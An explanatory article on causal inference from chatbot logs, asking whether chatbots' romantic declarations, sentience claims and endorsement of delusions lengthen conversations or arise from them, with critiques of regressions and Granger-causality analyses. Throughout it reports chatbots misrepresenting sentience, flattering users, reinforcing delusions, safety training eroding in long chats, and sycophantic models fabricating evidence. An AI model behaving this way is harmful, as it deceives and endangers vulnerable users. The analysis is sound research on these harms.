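# Does harmful chatbot behaviour lengthen conversations, or do long conversations produce it? Causal inference from chat logs

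## Why can a link between harmful behaviour and long conversations mean several different things?

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat histories of 19 people with reported psychological harm from chatbot use. They found that messages declaring romantic interest or presenting the chatbot as sentient were much more common in long conversations than in short ones, and wrote that these topics "could promote or result from user over-engagement".

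"Promote" and "result from" imply opposite causal directions. If the topics promote over-engagement, the chatbot is keeping people in conversation. If the topics result from it, the long conversation comes first and the strange messages follow. Moore and colleagues are careful about this distinction in their abstract, and they call for research that could establish causation, but in their conclusion they make the easy mistake of writing that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations".

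Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that generate each reply from the text of the conversation so far. Press reports and lawsuits have blamed chatbots for drawing some users into delusion, dependency or suicide. In November 2025 alone, two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Much of the evidence about such cases comes from conversation logs, the stored messages between a user and a chatbot. The users talked for as long as they liked, and researchers read the logs afterwards rather than running an experiment. Working out from the logs what would have happened if the chatbot had behaved differently is a problem of causal inference, a branch of statistics long used in medicine and economics but only recently applied to chat logs.

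### What a log holds, and what counts as long

The fullest logs come from ChatGPT's own export function, which includes the text of the messages, a time stamp for each, and the exact version of the model that replied. Many donated logs lack some of this information. PDF copies have no time stamps, and Moore and colleagues could not establish which model nine of their participants had used. Even a full export shows the user's state of mind only through what they typed, so a conversation that ends at message 40 looks the same whether the user got bored, fell asleep or opened a new window.

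ChatGPT's export stores a conversation as a tree. When a user regenerates a reply or edits an earlier message, the conversation forks, and an analyst has to pick one branch and drop the others. Moore and colleagues kept the branch that the export marked as current or, failing that, the deepest one. The rule is sensible, but it can hide the user's role in selecting replies. If a user regenerates a reply until a warmer one appears and then talks for an hour, the remaining thread shows the warm reply and the hour of talk, but not the cooler replies the user rejected. The researchers also left out hidden messages, such as system instructions, which the user never sees but which can influence the visible reply.

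Engagement means how much a person uses the chatbot, and it can be measured in several ways. The simplest is to count all the messages in a conversation. Moore and colleagues counted only the messages remaining after a given point, so that the behaviour came before the talk it might have caused. Time is harder to measure because people can leave an app open without talking. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of the mental-health chatbot Ash, therefore capped each session at 120 minutes. It also counted the days on which a person came back, which doesn't measure conversation length. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI welcomes daily, weekly or monthly returns but says that often "less time in the product is a sign it worked".

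The size of a result depends on how conversation length is measured. In *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot trial of mindfulness training, the median conversation had 7 user messages with one chatbot and 3 with the other, but median active time was only about a third longer (5.13 minutes against 3.84). Length also depends on how users divide their chats. One participant in Moore and colleagues' sample had 527 conversations with a median of 6 messages, while another had a single conversation of 1,302 messages. Some people open a new window for every question. Others keep one thread going for months, so their conversations are longer even if they don't talk more.

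### Five routes to the same pattern

A causal diagram is a set of arrows, each running from a cause to its effect. At least five different diagrams fit the finding.

The explanation that worries people most is that the harmful behaviour lengthens the conversation. For example, a user types goodnight, and the chatbot answers that it loves these talks and will be waiting. The user, touched or perhaps a little guilty, stays for another half hour. The causal diagram is a single chain: declaration of love → user keeps replying → longer conversation. If this chain accounts for the pattern, a chatbot that stopped declaring love would have shorter conversations.

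The link could also reflect reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is in fact the cause. Suppose someone plans a holiday with a chatbot over three hundred messages, and the tone gradually becomes more playful. The length of the conversation weakens the hold of the model's training, and a model that was businesslike in the morning declares its love by the evening. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI conceded that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the back-and-forth grows. Its example was a chatbot that correctly mentions a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that violates its safeguards.

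It is less clear how strongly long conversations produce harmful behaviour today. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI has since put an updated GPT-5 at over 95 per cent reliability in longer, more challenging conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described further changes aimed at risk that emerges over time. Most of the chats that Moore and colleagues analysed were with GPT-4o, an older model, so the effect may well have been stronger in their logs than it would be in logs collected now. If length causes the declarations, rather than the reverse, shorter sessions would contain fewer of them, and suppressing them would leave conversations as long as before.

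A third possibility is that neither causes the other, and a confounder influences both the behaviour and the length. Loneliness is the obvious candidate. A lonely person might start a conversation intending to talk until bedtime and address the chatbot as a partner, which leads the chatbot to declare its love. Loneliness then explains both the long conversation and the affectionate messages that prompted the declaration. The person would have talked until bedtime even without the declaration.

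Confounders can be features of the task or the product as well as traits of the user. One of Moore and colleagues' participants was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character, and developed romantic feelings after it produced love letters. Writing a screenplay takes many messages and often calls for love letters, so the task alone could explain both the length of the conversation and its romantic content, though we can't conclude that it did in this case. Product design can have a similar effect. *Worth the Wait?* (2026), using 324,029 conversations from a site where visitors compare models, found that slower first answers lead to fewer follow-up questions. A model version that replied faster and also flattered more would therefore have longer conversations containing more flattery, even if the flattery didn't make users stay.

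Fourth, the researchers' own methods can produce the link. In the simplest case, this happens because longer conversations contain more replies, and so more chances for the behaviour to occur. Suppose every chatbot reply has a 1 per cent chance of containing a claim to be sentient, whatever the user does and however far along the conversation is. If a turn is one user message and the reply to it, about 10 per cent of ten-turn conversations will contain at least one such claim, compared with about 87 per cent of two-hundred-turn conversations. An analyst who sorts conversations by whether they contain the behaviour will therefore find a strong link to length. Measuring the rate per reply, which is 1 per cent in conversations of any length, removes this source of the link.

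The way logs reach researchers can also create a link. Someone who spent all night debugging code with a chatbot has a very long conversation but no reason to join a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Someone who closed the window after a chatbot made one unsettling declaration of love has little reason to join either. If researchers recruit through such a group and miss both kinds of user, their sample will contain long conversations with the harmful behaviour, plus short, ordinary ones from the same users' accounts. Length and harmful behaviour can then appear linked because both affect which logs reach the researchers. Moore and colleagues recruited partly through such a group and dropped logs that showed no evidence of delusions. This suited their aim of describing severe cases, but it makes comparisons of length harder to generalise to other users.

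Fifth, both directions may operate at once. A user calls the chatbot "my love" as a joke, and the chatbot plays along. The user stays a little longer and jokes a little less, and as endearments accumulate, further ones become more likely. Over time, the loop forms a chain: endearment at turn 5 → user stays → warmer and longer history → declaration at turn 20 → user stays again. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) described a similar loop for beliefs, called "bidirectional belief amplification". Its evidence was 300 simulations in which paranoia in a simulated user drove paranoia in the chatbot's replies and vice versa, though the paper acknowledges that simulated users are a weak guide to human minds. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the loop with a rival account in which users' delusions would have developed similarly whatever the chatbot wrote.

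When harmful behaviour and conversation length form a loop, each affects the other, so the useful question is how large each effect is. Real logs probably mix several of the five routes, in proportions that differ from user to user.

The right response depends on which explanation is correct. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots should not produce messages that misrepresent their sentience or show romantic or platonic interest in users. There are decent grounds for this rule even if it doesn't shorten conversations, since a false claim to be sentient also misleads people in short ones. But if loneliness explains most of the link, lonely people would talk for just as long without these messages.

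### The conversation that did not happen

Suppose that at turn 20 of a conversation, a chatbot could either declare love or say something merely friendly, and that the user would write 50 more messages after the declaration but 45 after the friendly reply. Statisticians call these two numbers potential outcomes, and they define the causal effect of the declaration in this conversation as the difference between them, 5 messages. The chatbot sends only one reply, so even a complete log records only one of the two numbers and can't show the effect.

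Researchers therefore compare conversations with one another, and the confounder can distort that comparison. In a hypothetical group of twenty users, ten are lonely and would write 50 more messages whatever the chatbot said, and ten are busy and would write 10, so the declaration has no effect on anybody. But the lonely users write affectionately, and eight of them receive a declaration, compared with two of the busy ones. Conversations with a declaration then average 42 further messages (eight at 50 and two at 10), more than twice the average of 18 for conversations without one. Moore and colleagues' figure for romantic messages is also "more than twice", so an effect cannot be inferred from the size of the ratio alone.

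The general rule, for which the twenty users are a special case, is an identity. Write B = 1 for conversations with the behaviour and B = 0 for those without, Y for the messages that follow, Y(1) and Y(0) for the two potential outcomes, and E for an average:

E[Y | B = 1] − E[Y | B = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | B = 1] + (E[Y(0) | B = 1] − E[Y(0) | B = 0])

The left side is the gap that an analyst can see in the logs. The first term on the right is the average effect of the behaviour where it occurred. The bracket is the gap that would have existed even without the behaviour, because the two groups of conversations involved different people. In the example, the visible gap is 24, the effect is 0 and the bracket is 24. Most methods for analysing logs are ways to make the bracket zero or to argue that it is small.

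Studying reverse causation means comparing a different pair of futures. The outcome is whether the chatbot's next reply contains a declaration of love, and the comparison varies the conversation history, with the same user message coming after either five turns or two hundred. Someone could estimate the effect of such declarations on conversation length perfectly and still know nothing about the reverse effect. Researchers who do causal inference therefore usually name the estimand before choosing a method. An estimand is the exact quantity that a study tries to estimate, defined by which two futures it compares, for whom, and on what measure.

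### Which effect of the behaviour?

Even when the direction of causation is known, "the effect of the behaviour" can mean several things. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) distinguished these meanings for political science, where researchers increasingly use chatbot conversations as treatments in experiments. Their running example is a study of whether a civil or an uncivil chatbot changes people's attitudes to democratic institutions. Four of their estimands apply most directly to declarations of love.

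| Estimand | What differs between the two futures | The question for declarations of love |
|---|---|---|
| Message effect | One chatbot message, after an identical history | Does this declaration, at this point, lead to more messages afterwards? |
| Feature effect | A property of the whole conversation | Would a romantic conversation have been shorter had it not been romantic? |
| Exposure effect | The accumulated amount of that property | Do ten declarations keep a person talking longer than one? |
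| Policy effect | The rules by which the chatbot generates all its replies | Do people talk more with a chatbot set up to be affectionate than with a reserved one? |

Fresh and Shin's list also includes the opening message, assignment to an experimental condition and the entire conversation, word for word.

Estimating the message effect, the narrowest of these, requires three conditions that are hard to meet. First, once the analyst has accounted for the history, nothing else may influence both the next message and the outcome. Second, the message must amount to the same treatment wherever it appears, which is doubtful. Fresh and Shin imagine a chatbot writing "I understand your concern about democratic institutions", which is sympathetic after a long respectful exchange but sounds sarcastic after a run of dismissive replies. "I love you" is surely worse, since it can be a line in a play,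 a joke about a well-formatted spreadsheet, or a statement that the user takes as fact. Third, both kinds of message have to occur after similar histories. If a model never declares love to people asking about tax, tax conversations can't show what such a declaration would do. A history of two hundred turns is also nearly unique, so exact matches hardly exist.

Studying a feature of the whole conversation adds another difficulty, which Fresh and Shin call feature bundling. Chatbot messages differ in several properties at once. A reply that declares love may also be longer, more personal, and end with a question. If the question keeps the user typing, a developer could remove every declaration, leave the questions in, and see no change in conversation length. Choosing at random between whole messages would not solve this, because the properties would still occur together.

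Using length as the outcome creates a further problem that Fresh and Shin's own example does not have. They measure their outcome, an attitude, after the conversation has ended, and they treat length as one of the properties that may accompany incivility. When length is the outcome, it is part of the same conversation whose features are supposed to explain it. This affects measures of exposure most. A conversation of five turns has no room for ten declarations, so the number of declarations will rise with the number of messages even if users ignore the declarations. Researchers could measure exposure in a fixed early stretch, say the first twenty turns, and count only later turns as the outcome, but the result would apply only to conversations that reached turn twenty. They could instead use an outcome outside the conversation, such as whether the person returns within a week, but this would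 measure return visits rather than length.

The policy effect is the easiest to estimate well. A researcher can randomly assign users to an affectionate or a reserved chatbot and compare how long the two groups talk. Random assignment makes the bracketed term in the identity above zero on average, but it does not guarantee that the policy stays the same throughout the study. Fresh and Shin add that as a separate condition, which would fail if a company updated its model halfway through or if a chatbot carried lessons from one user's conversations into another's. A company faces the same comparison when it decides which version to release. However, the comparison cannot identify which feature of the chatbot causes the difference. The affectionate chatbot may keep people talking longer because it declares love, asks more questions, or is nicer to talk to.

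Comparing participants by what the chatbot actually wrote to them does not solve this problem, even within the experiment. Fresh and Shin explain why with two invented participants. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll are both randomly assigned to the uncivil chatbot and receive the same opening. The therapist steers the exchange towards civility, and the chatbot goes along because it has learned from human text how people respond to a calming voice. The troll answers with an insult and the conversation escalates. The chatbot had the same instructions in both conversations, yet the therapist experienced very little incivility and the troll a great deal. The difference came from who they were, which probably also influences what they think of democratic institutions. Comparing "high incivility" with "low incivility" conversations would therefore largely mean comparing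 people like the troll with people like the therapist.

This problem predates chatbots. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (2020) dealt with a version of it in the logs of a text-message crisis counselling service, where a counsellor's habits show up only in conversations that the person in distress also shapes. The paper compared naive estimators with more careful ones.

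The same reasoning applies to declarations of love. Suppose half of a large group is randomly assigned a chatbot with instructions to be affectionate. A recently widowed man who replies warmly may receive forty declarations in an evening, while a student who wants help with a spreadsheet formula may receive one and ignore it. Comparing the two randomised groups is still fair. Comparing people who received many declarations with people who received few is not, because only the chatbot's instructions were randomised, and the number of declarations also depended on how each person replied. The assignment could still serve as an instrument, something that shifts the behaviour and affects length in no other way, but instructions to be affectionate almost certainly change more than the number of declarations. Fresh and Shin also suggest randomising within the conversation, by letting chance pick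 the chatbot's next message at chosen turns. The result then holds only for the kinds of conversation history in which messages were randomised.

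## How was the link measured, and what does the calculation show?

Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from their 19 participants, one of whom died by suicide. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. In nine of the logs the user developed a pseudoscientific theory, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine contained extended discussion of whether the AI was sentient.

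The researchers wrote 28 codes, each labelling one kind of message. Some describe the user (expressing isolation, for example) and others the chatbot (claiming that the user's ideas have cosmic importance). A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read every message together with the three before it and scored how well the message matched each code on a scale from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match. The labels contain errors, but the labels for the chatbot's romantic messages and sentience claims agreed with human readers better than the labels for most other codes did.

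The definitions of these two codes affect what the results mean. The romantic code covers any message in which the chatbot explicitly expresses attraction, affection or desire for a romantic relationship with the user, including in roleplay. The sentience code covers any claim or implication that the chatbot has feelings or is conscious, and its listed examples include "I love you". A plain declaration of love therefore fits both codes. The model labelled 45,086 chatbot messages as romantic and 50,613 as claiming or implying sentience, and the two sets must overlap a good deal.

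### The regression

For each code, the researchers ran a separate regression, a method that fits a formula to data. Each row of data was one message. The outcome was the number of messages still to come in that conversation, on a logarithmic scale. The formula, from appendix B.2 of the paper, was:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × code + β₂ × fraction completed + error

Code is 1 if the message has the label and 0 if it doesn't. Fraction completed is the message's position divided by the conversation's length, so message 30 of 120 has the value 0.25. For codes that describe the chatbot, the regression used only chatbot messages. Because the outcome is a logarithm, raising e to the power β₁ gives the ratio of interest. A ratio of 2 means that coded messages were followed by twice as many messages as uncoded ones at the same fraction.

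Without the fraction, any behaviour that tends to come early, such as a greeting, would predict a long remainder simply because most of the conversation is still ahead.

After a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After a chatbot message that claimed sentience, it was more than 50 per cent longer. (The paper says "more than 50% as long", which could literally mean shorter, but the coefficient is positive.) The codes for the chatbot misrepresenting its abilities and for it giving the user or their ideas grand significance were also among the seven with the largest positive estimates. Each code had its own regression, and a declaration of love counts towards both the romance and sentience codes, so the sentience result may partly repeat the romance result.

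Working message by message also removes the link that arises only because long conversations contain more replies. The result therefore shows that, in these logs, romantic messages make up a larger share of long conversations than of short ones. Whether those messages helped make the conversations long is a separate question, and the fraction completed is a poor control for answering it.

### What holding the fraction fixed does

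Write T for the total number of messages in a conversation, t for the position of one message and f for the fraction completed, which is t/T. The number of messages remaining is T − t, and since t = fT, this equals T × (1 − f). In logarithms:

log(messages remaining) = log T + log(1 − f)

Two messages at the same fraction f have the same value of log(1 − f), so any difference between them in messages remaining must come from the total length T, through log T. For example, message 30 of 120 has 90 messages after it, and message 3 of 12 has 9. Both the messages remaining and the total lengths differ by a factor of 10.

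So at a fixed fraction, the regression compares the total lengths of whole conversations, even though it appears to measure only what came after a message. Those totals include the messages that came before. If a declaration of love appears at message 30, the regression also attributes the 29 earlier messages to it.

The fraction also can't be calculated until the conversation has finished. A user who has just read message 30 may be a quarter of the way through or one message from the end, depending on what they do next. The regression therefore uses the outcome to decide which messages to compare. Estimating the message effect described earlier would require comparing two possible futures that follow the same history, whereas matching on the fraction can pair message 30 of one conversation with message 3 of another.

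### A large ratio from no effect

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Of 1,000 conversations, 900 have 10 messages and 100 have 100 messages. The lengths are fixed in advance, so nothing the chatbot writes can change them. The behaviour appears in 2 per cent of the first ten messages of any conversation and in 20 per cent of later ones, perhaps because the model's training has less effect as the history grows.

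In the short conversations, the halfway point is message 5, which shows the behaviour 2 per cent of the time, and five messages follow it. In the long ones, it is message 50, which shows the behaviour 20 per cent of the time, and 50 messages follow it.

| Message at the halfway point | From short conversations (5 remaining) | From long conversations (50 remaining) | Typical number remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
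| With the behaviour | 18 | 20 | 16.8 |
| Without the behaviour | 882 | 80 | 6.1 |

The last column is a geometric mean (the average of the logarithms, converted back), because a regression on logarithms compares this kind of average. Messages with the behaviour have about 2.8 times as many messages after them as those without it, or 3.3 times as many with ordinary averages. The behaviour has no effect on length in this calculation, so an analyst who read the 2.8 as an effect would wrongly conclude that the behaviour nearly triples the rest of the conversation.

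The ratio is also 2.8 when 90 per cent of the conversation is over and only 1 or 10 messages are left, which suggests that it has little to do with what follows a message. Comparing messages by their number, instead of by the fraction of the conversation completed, gives the correct ratio here, 1 at every message number. At message 5, the behaviour is equally common in short and long conversations, so it doesn't predict how many messages remain. At message 50, only the long conversations are still going, and all of them have 50 messages left.

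In this example, long conversations produce the behaviour, but the regression result looks as if the behaviour lengthens conversations. A result as large as "more than twice as long" could therefore occur even if the behaviour had no effect on length, though the example doesn't show that this happened in the real logs.

### Real effects come out too small

Although the method can exaggerate the effect, holding the fraction fixed tends to hide part of it when the behaviour does lengthen a conversation. The published ratio is therefore not necessarily an upper limit.

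Suppose a conversation would have ended after 40 messages, but a declaration of love at message 20 extends it to 50. Thirty messages now follow the declaration instead of 20, so the remainder is 1.5 times as long as it would have been. The extension also moves the declaration from 50 per cent of the way through the conversation to 40 per cent. The regression therefore compares it with message 16 of an otherwise similar conversation that ended at 40, which has 24 messages after it. This gives a ratio of 30 to 24, or 1.25, which is also the ratio of the total lengths, 50 to 40.

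The method understates the effect more when the message comes later. If a declaration at message 36 doubled the rest of the conversation from four messages to eight, the whole conversation would be only a tenth longer. The published ratios could therefore combine an understated effect with a pattern like the one in the table, which only looks like an effect under this method. The ratios don't show how much of each there is.

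### The straight line and the last message

Two details make the comparison of total lengths approximate. The first is that the regression uses a straight line as its control, while the term log(1 − f) falls gently for most of a conversation and steeply near the end. If messages are spread evenly through long conversations, the best-fitting line is too high at the start, too low in the middle and much too high at the very end. Even if total lengths did not differ, a rare behaviour that occurred only about two-thirds of the way through would get a ratio of about 1.5, and one that occurred only in opening messages would get about 0.6.

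Few behaviours are this concentrated, so the error for real codes is probably much smaller. Still, 1.5 is close to the size of the sentience result, so the distribution of sentience claims across the conversation is worth checking. Replacing the line with the correct curve would remove this error, but the regression would then compare total lengths exactly, and the main problem would remain.

The last message of each conversation has no messages after it, and zero has no logarithm. Moore and colleagues do not give a rule in the appendix for these 4,761 messages, which are a little over 1 per cent of the data. An analyst could drop them, but that would delete the clearest evidence that the behaviour can end a conversation. For example, if a user finds a chatbot's declaration of love creepy and closes the window, that declaration is the last message.

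Analysts often avoid the problem by adding one to every count before taking the logarithm. This keeps conversations that end abruptly in the data but makes the ratio harder to interpret. *Logs with zeros?* (2022), a paper on the same practice in economics, proves that average effects defined this way should not be read as percentages, because they depend on the units of the outcome. Counting turns instead of messages could change the answer, and the size of the change would depend on how much the behaviour alters the chance of a zero count.

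For the invented conversations, the two methods give similar results. The full regression on all their messages gives a ratio of about 2.6 when the last messages are dropped and about 2.4 when one is added to every count. Both are far from the true value of 1.

### People with different habits

In the invented example, all 1,000 conversations could belong to one person. Differences between people can produce a similar ratio even if the behaviour does not become more common as a conversation goes on.

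In a hypothetical example, Anna has 100 conversations of 20 messages each and Ben has 10 conversations of 200 messages each, so each user contributes 2,000 messages. Romantic messages are spread evenly through the conversations and make up 1 per cent of Anna's messages and 20 per cent of Ben's. Ben's long conversations therefore contain 400 of the 420 romantic messages but only 1,600 of the 3,580 others, and the regression gives a ratio of about 3.2. But each user's conversations are all the same length, so romance cannot predict length within either user's log.

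A participant effect, which gives each person their own baseline in the formula, would reduce the ratio to 1 in this case. The published formula has no participant effects, but among participants with more than one conversation, the median length ranged from 6 messages to 196. The three participants who exchanged the most messages had medians of 31, 106 and 196, compared with an overall median of 14, and they account for 57 per cent of the data.

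The paper's counts suggest that romantic messages were concentrated among heavy users. If chatbots sent about half of all messages, then roughly 23 per cent of chatbot messages were romantic. But the average of the 19 participants' individual rates, which counts everyone equally, was 9.1 per cent. The average is lower because participants with more messages tended to have a higher share of romantic ones. For sentience claims, the two figures are much closer, at roughly 26 per cent and 21.2 per cent. This is consistent with the larger length ratio for romance than for sentience, though two codes are far too few to establish a pattern.

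Adding participant effects would not settle the question, though it is an obvious next step. They would not help with the 1,000 conversations if one person had held them all. And if an affectionate chatbot got Ben into the habit of talking for 200 messages at a time, his high baseline is part of the harm, but a model with participant effects would leave it out because it compares him only with himself.

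### How much can 19 people show?

The paper's error bars come from standard errors clustered by participant. A standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample. The simplest formula treats every message as independent, which is wrong here because all the messages in a conversation share one total length. Clustering allows messages from the same person to be related in any way and assumes only that different people are independent.

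*Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), explains how large the correction for clustering can be. With M observations in each cluster and a correlation of ρ between the terms that each observation contributes to the estimate, the simple formula understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (M − 1)ρ. Clustering was the right choice here because Moore's participants have about 10,300 chatbot messages each on average. With that many, even a correlation of 0.01 would make the true variance about 104 times as large as the simple formula gives, and the standard error about ten times as large.

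Clustering changes the width of the interval around the ratio but not the ratio itself, so the regression would still give 2.8 for the halfway messages in the table. Even with a narrow interval, a comparison of total lengths does not show whether harmful behaviour lengthens conversations.

The intervals may also be too narrow. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the method relies on theory for large samples and can be unreliable when there are few clusters, even if there are many messages. In the simulations in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026), the most widely used version of the method tended to produce false positives more often than the intended 5 per cent of the time, even with 50 clusters. Moore's sample has 19 clusters, one for each user, and 14 of those users received at least five romantic messages from a chatbot.

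The clusters are also very unequal in size, with one participant supplying 121,415 messages, or 31 per cent of the total. Chiang, Sasaki and Wang (2023), in *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data*, showed that the usual confidence intervals fail when the largest cluster has too much influence on the result. A common condition for trusting these intervals is that the square of the largest cluster's size, divided by the total number of observations, should be close to zero. This ratio is about 37,600 for the full set of messages. It exceeded 1,000 in only five of the 31 economics articles that Chiang and colleagues examined.

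That condition is stricter than necessary, so failing it doesn't prove that the intervals are wrong. But the largest cluster's contribution to the estimate does have to be small enough to ignore, which is hard to believe when one person supplied almost a third of the data. In one case that Chiang and colleagues calculated, a test meant to give false positives 5 per cent of the time gave them 25 per cent of the time.

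Someone with access to the logs could check whether the result depends on one participant by rerunning the regression 19 times, leaving out a different person each time. If the romance ratio fell from above 2 to 1.2 without one person, it would largely describe that person. If it barely changed whoever was left out, it would be a more reliable description of the group, but not stronger evidence of a causal effect.

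### From "correlations" to "promoted"

Moore and colleagues write in their discussion that "our work shows correlations", and the regression supports that description. It does not support the word "promoted" in their conclusion, which implies causation. They also suggest in the discussion, more cautiously, that the chatbots' "conversation tactics may be leading to excessive use", but the regression cannot establish that either.

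The researchers' suspicion also rested on a close reading of the logs. They judged that beliefs about sentience and romance played a key role in how much participants used the chatbots, and this judgement also informs their policy recommendations. Close reading can find evidence that a count of messages misses, such as a user writing that they stayed because the chatbot seemed lonely. But the logs don't show how long the same person would have talked to a more reserved chatbot. A parallel study by the same group, from Mehta and colleagues, examines how user and chatbot influence each other's delusional messages, not what makes conversations long.

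Public accounts can omit this distinction. *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), an article from Stanford HAI, the university institute that partly funded the study, reports that AI systems "tend to extend conversations". It also describes the data as "19 real conversations", but the study covered 4,761 conversations from 19 people.

If "promoted" means that each romantic message doubled the length of a conversation, the numbers become impossible. Ten such messages would multiply the length by 1,024, so a conversation of 14 messages, the median in these logs, would grow to more than 14,000, nearly three times the longest in the study. The doubling must instead describe the conversations in which romantic messages are common, and those may differ from the others in their users, their topics and what happened before the first romantic message.

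## Can the order of messages show who influences whom?

Comparing the lengths of whole conversations ignores much of what a log records, including who wrote what first. If a user announces a new law of physics and the chatbot agrees in its next message, the agreement can't have caused the announcement. Mehta and colleagues used the order of messages to study delusional messages in the same 19 people's logs. Their study is the most developed attempt so far to infer the direction of influence from chat logs.

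The method rests on an idea that the economist Clive Granger formalised in 1969. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if its past helps to predict the other beyond what the other's own past already predicts. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, defines it by comparing two forecasts of the next value of Y. One forecast uses the past of everything measured, and the other uses the same information minus the past of X. X Granger-causes Y if

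variance of the error with X's past < variance of the error without X's past

The comparison with Y's own past makes this test stricter than a correlation. A user who has written ten delusional messages in a row will probably write another, whatever the chatbot does. The chatbot's messages count as an influence only if including them improves that prediction. *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (2023) describes the same approach for sequences of labelled events such as messages. It starts with a model that includes every type of event and tests whether leaving out one type makes the fit worse.

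One variable can help predict another without causing it. In Elvira's example, breathing affects both heart rate and blood pressure, which don't affect each other. An analyst who records only heart rate and blood pressure may still find that one predicts the other, because each carries information about breathing. To rule this out, the analyst has to assume that the data include every relevant driver. Chat logs violate this assumption, as well as another that Elvira lists, that the measurements contain no noise.

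The method can also miss a real influence. If a chatbot endorsed a user's theory in every reply, the endorsement would never vary, so it couldn't predict anything, even if it was sustaining the user's belief.

### Four pathways

A language model labelled each of 390,447 messages as endorsing a delusion or not, meaning that the writer appeared to believe something impossible or highly implausible. Jokes and fiction did not count. The model labelled 28.6 per cent of the chatbots' messages and 15.3 per cent of the users' as endorsing a delusion.

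Mehta and colleagues then predicted each label from earlier ones along four pathways: chatbot to human, human to chatbot, chatbot to itself and human to self. For a user's message, the formula is:

log-odds of a delusional message = α + β₁ × z₁ + β₂ × z₂

The formula uses the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that the message is delusional divided by the probability that it isn't. The baseline, α, differs from person to person. The two z terms are running scores, one for the chatbot's earlier delusional messages and one for the user's own. Each delusional message adds 1 to the relevant score, which then shrinks by a fixed proportion at each user turn. The score builds up if delusional messages add to it faster than it shrinks. The β terms convert the scores into log-odds. The chatbot's messages have a formula of the same form.

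To test whether the chatbot-to-human pathway mattered, the researchers refitted the model without it. This removed three parameters: the pathway's average strength, how much that strength varied between people, and its rate of decay. The fit got much worse, with a chi-squared statistic of 2988.49 on 3 degrees of freedom. If the pathway added nothing, a value above about 7.8 would occur only 5 per cent of the time under the standard approximation. So in these logs, chatbots' delusional messages Granger-cause users' delusional messages.

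The chi-squared statistic is so large partly because there are so many messages, so its size is not evidence of a large influence. On average across the 180,921 user messages, the improved model gave what users actually wrote a probability about 0.8 per cent higher. Most user messages are ordinary and easy to predict, so this small average gain could still hide a useful improvement at the moments that matter.

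### What the coefficients mean

The last column of this table, calculated from the other two, gives the factor by which one delusional message multiplies the odds that the receiving side's next message will also be delusional.

| Pathway | Coefficient (β) | Half-life, in turns of the one influenced | Odds at the next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 |
| Chatbot to human | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 |
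| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 |
| Human to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 |

In this model a message's influence decays once before it first acts, so the coefficient of 5.68 is larger than the effect on the chatbot's next reply. The decay rate for influence from human to chatbot is 1.51 per turn, which makes that effect 5.68 × e^(−1.51), or about 1.25 in log-odds. This multiplies the odds of a delusional reply by 3.5. For a chatbot with the average baseline, the chance rises from 7 per cent to 21 per cent. If nothing else raises it, the chance falls to 9 per cent at the following reply and almost to 7 per cent at the one after that.

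In the other direction, one delusional message from the chatbot raises the chance of a delusional user message from about 5 per cent to 8 per cent, after which the chance falls to 6 per cent and then 5. Mehta and colleagues correctly describe this influence as longer-lasting than the user's influence on the chatbot, but both nearly disappear within three or four turns. Summed over all later turns, one delusional message from a user still adds more to the chatbot's log-odds of a delusional message (about 1.6) than one from the chatbot adds to the user's (about 0.9).

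The chatbot's influence on itself lasts much longer. A single delusional reply raises the chance that the next one is delusional from 7 per cent to 17 per cent, and five replies later the chance is still close to 10 per cent. Its contributions add up to about 4. The researchers concluded that this was the dominant pathway, and that people set delusions off while the chatbot keeps them going. An obvious mechanism is that the model generates each reply from a conversation that includes its own earlier replies. The researchers recommend that developers test whether a chatbot can recover after it has sent a harmful message, which most evaluations don't check.

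The largest coefficient, for the human-to-chatbot pathway, is also the least stable. An earlier version of the paper, using the same messages, estimated it at 2.57, with a confidence interval from −3.16 to 8.31. The revised interval runs from 4.35 to 7.01. The other coefficients hardly changed, but a safety argument should not rely on the exact strength of the human-to-chatbot pathway.

### The feedback account and its sceptics

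The model was an attempt to decide whether user and chatbot strengthen each other's false beliefs in a loop, or whether the delusions would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot wrote. *Technological folie à deux* tested the loop in simulations, using a method much like Mehta's. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played both the user and the chatbot for ten turns, and another copy rated the paranoia of every message from 1 to 10. From one message to the next, the coefficient was 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot. The paper describes many aspects of its proposal as speculative.

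Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that the loop doesn't require a gullible user. Their simulated user updates beliefs by the rules of probability and starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round, the user voices an opinion drawn from their current belief, and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks the evidence at random and reports it truthfully, while a sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.

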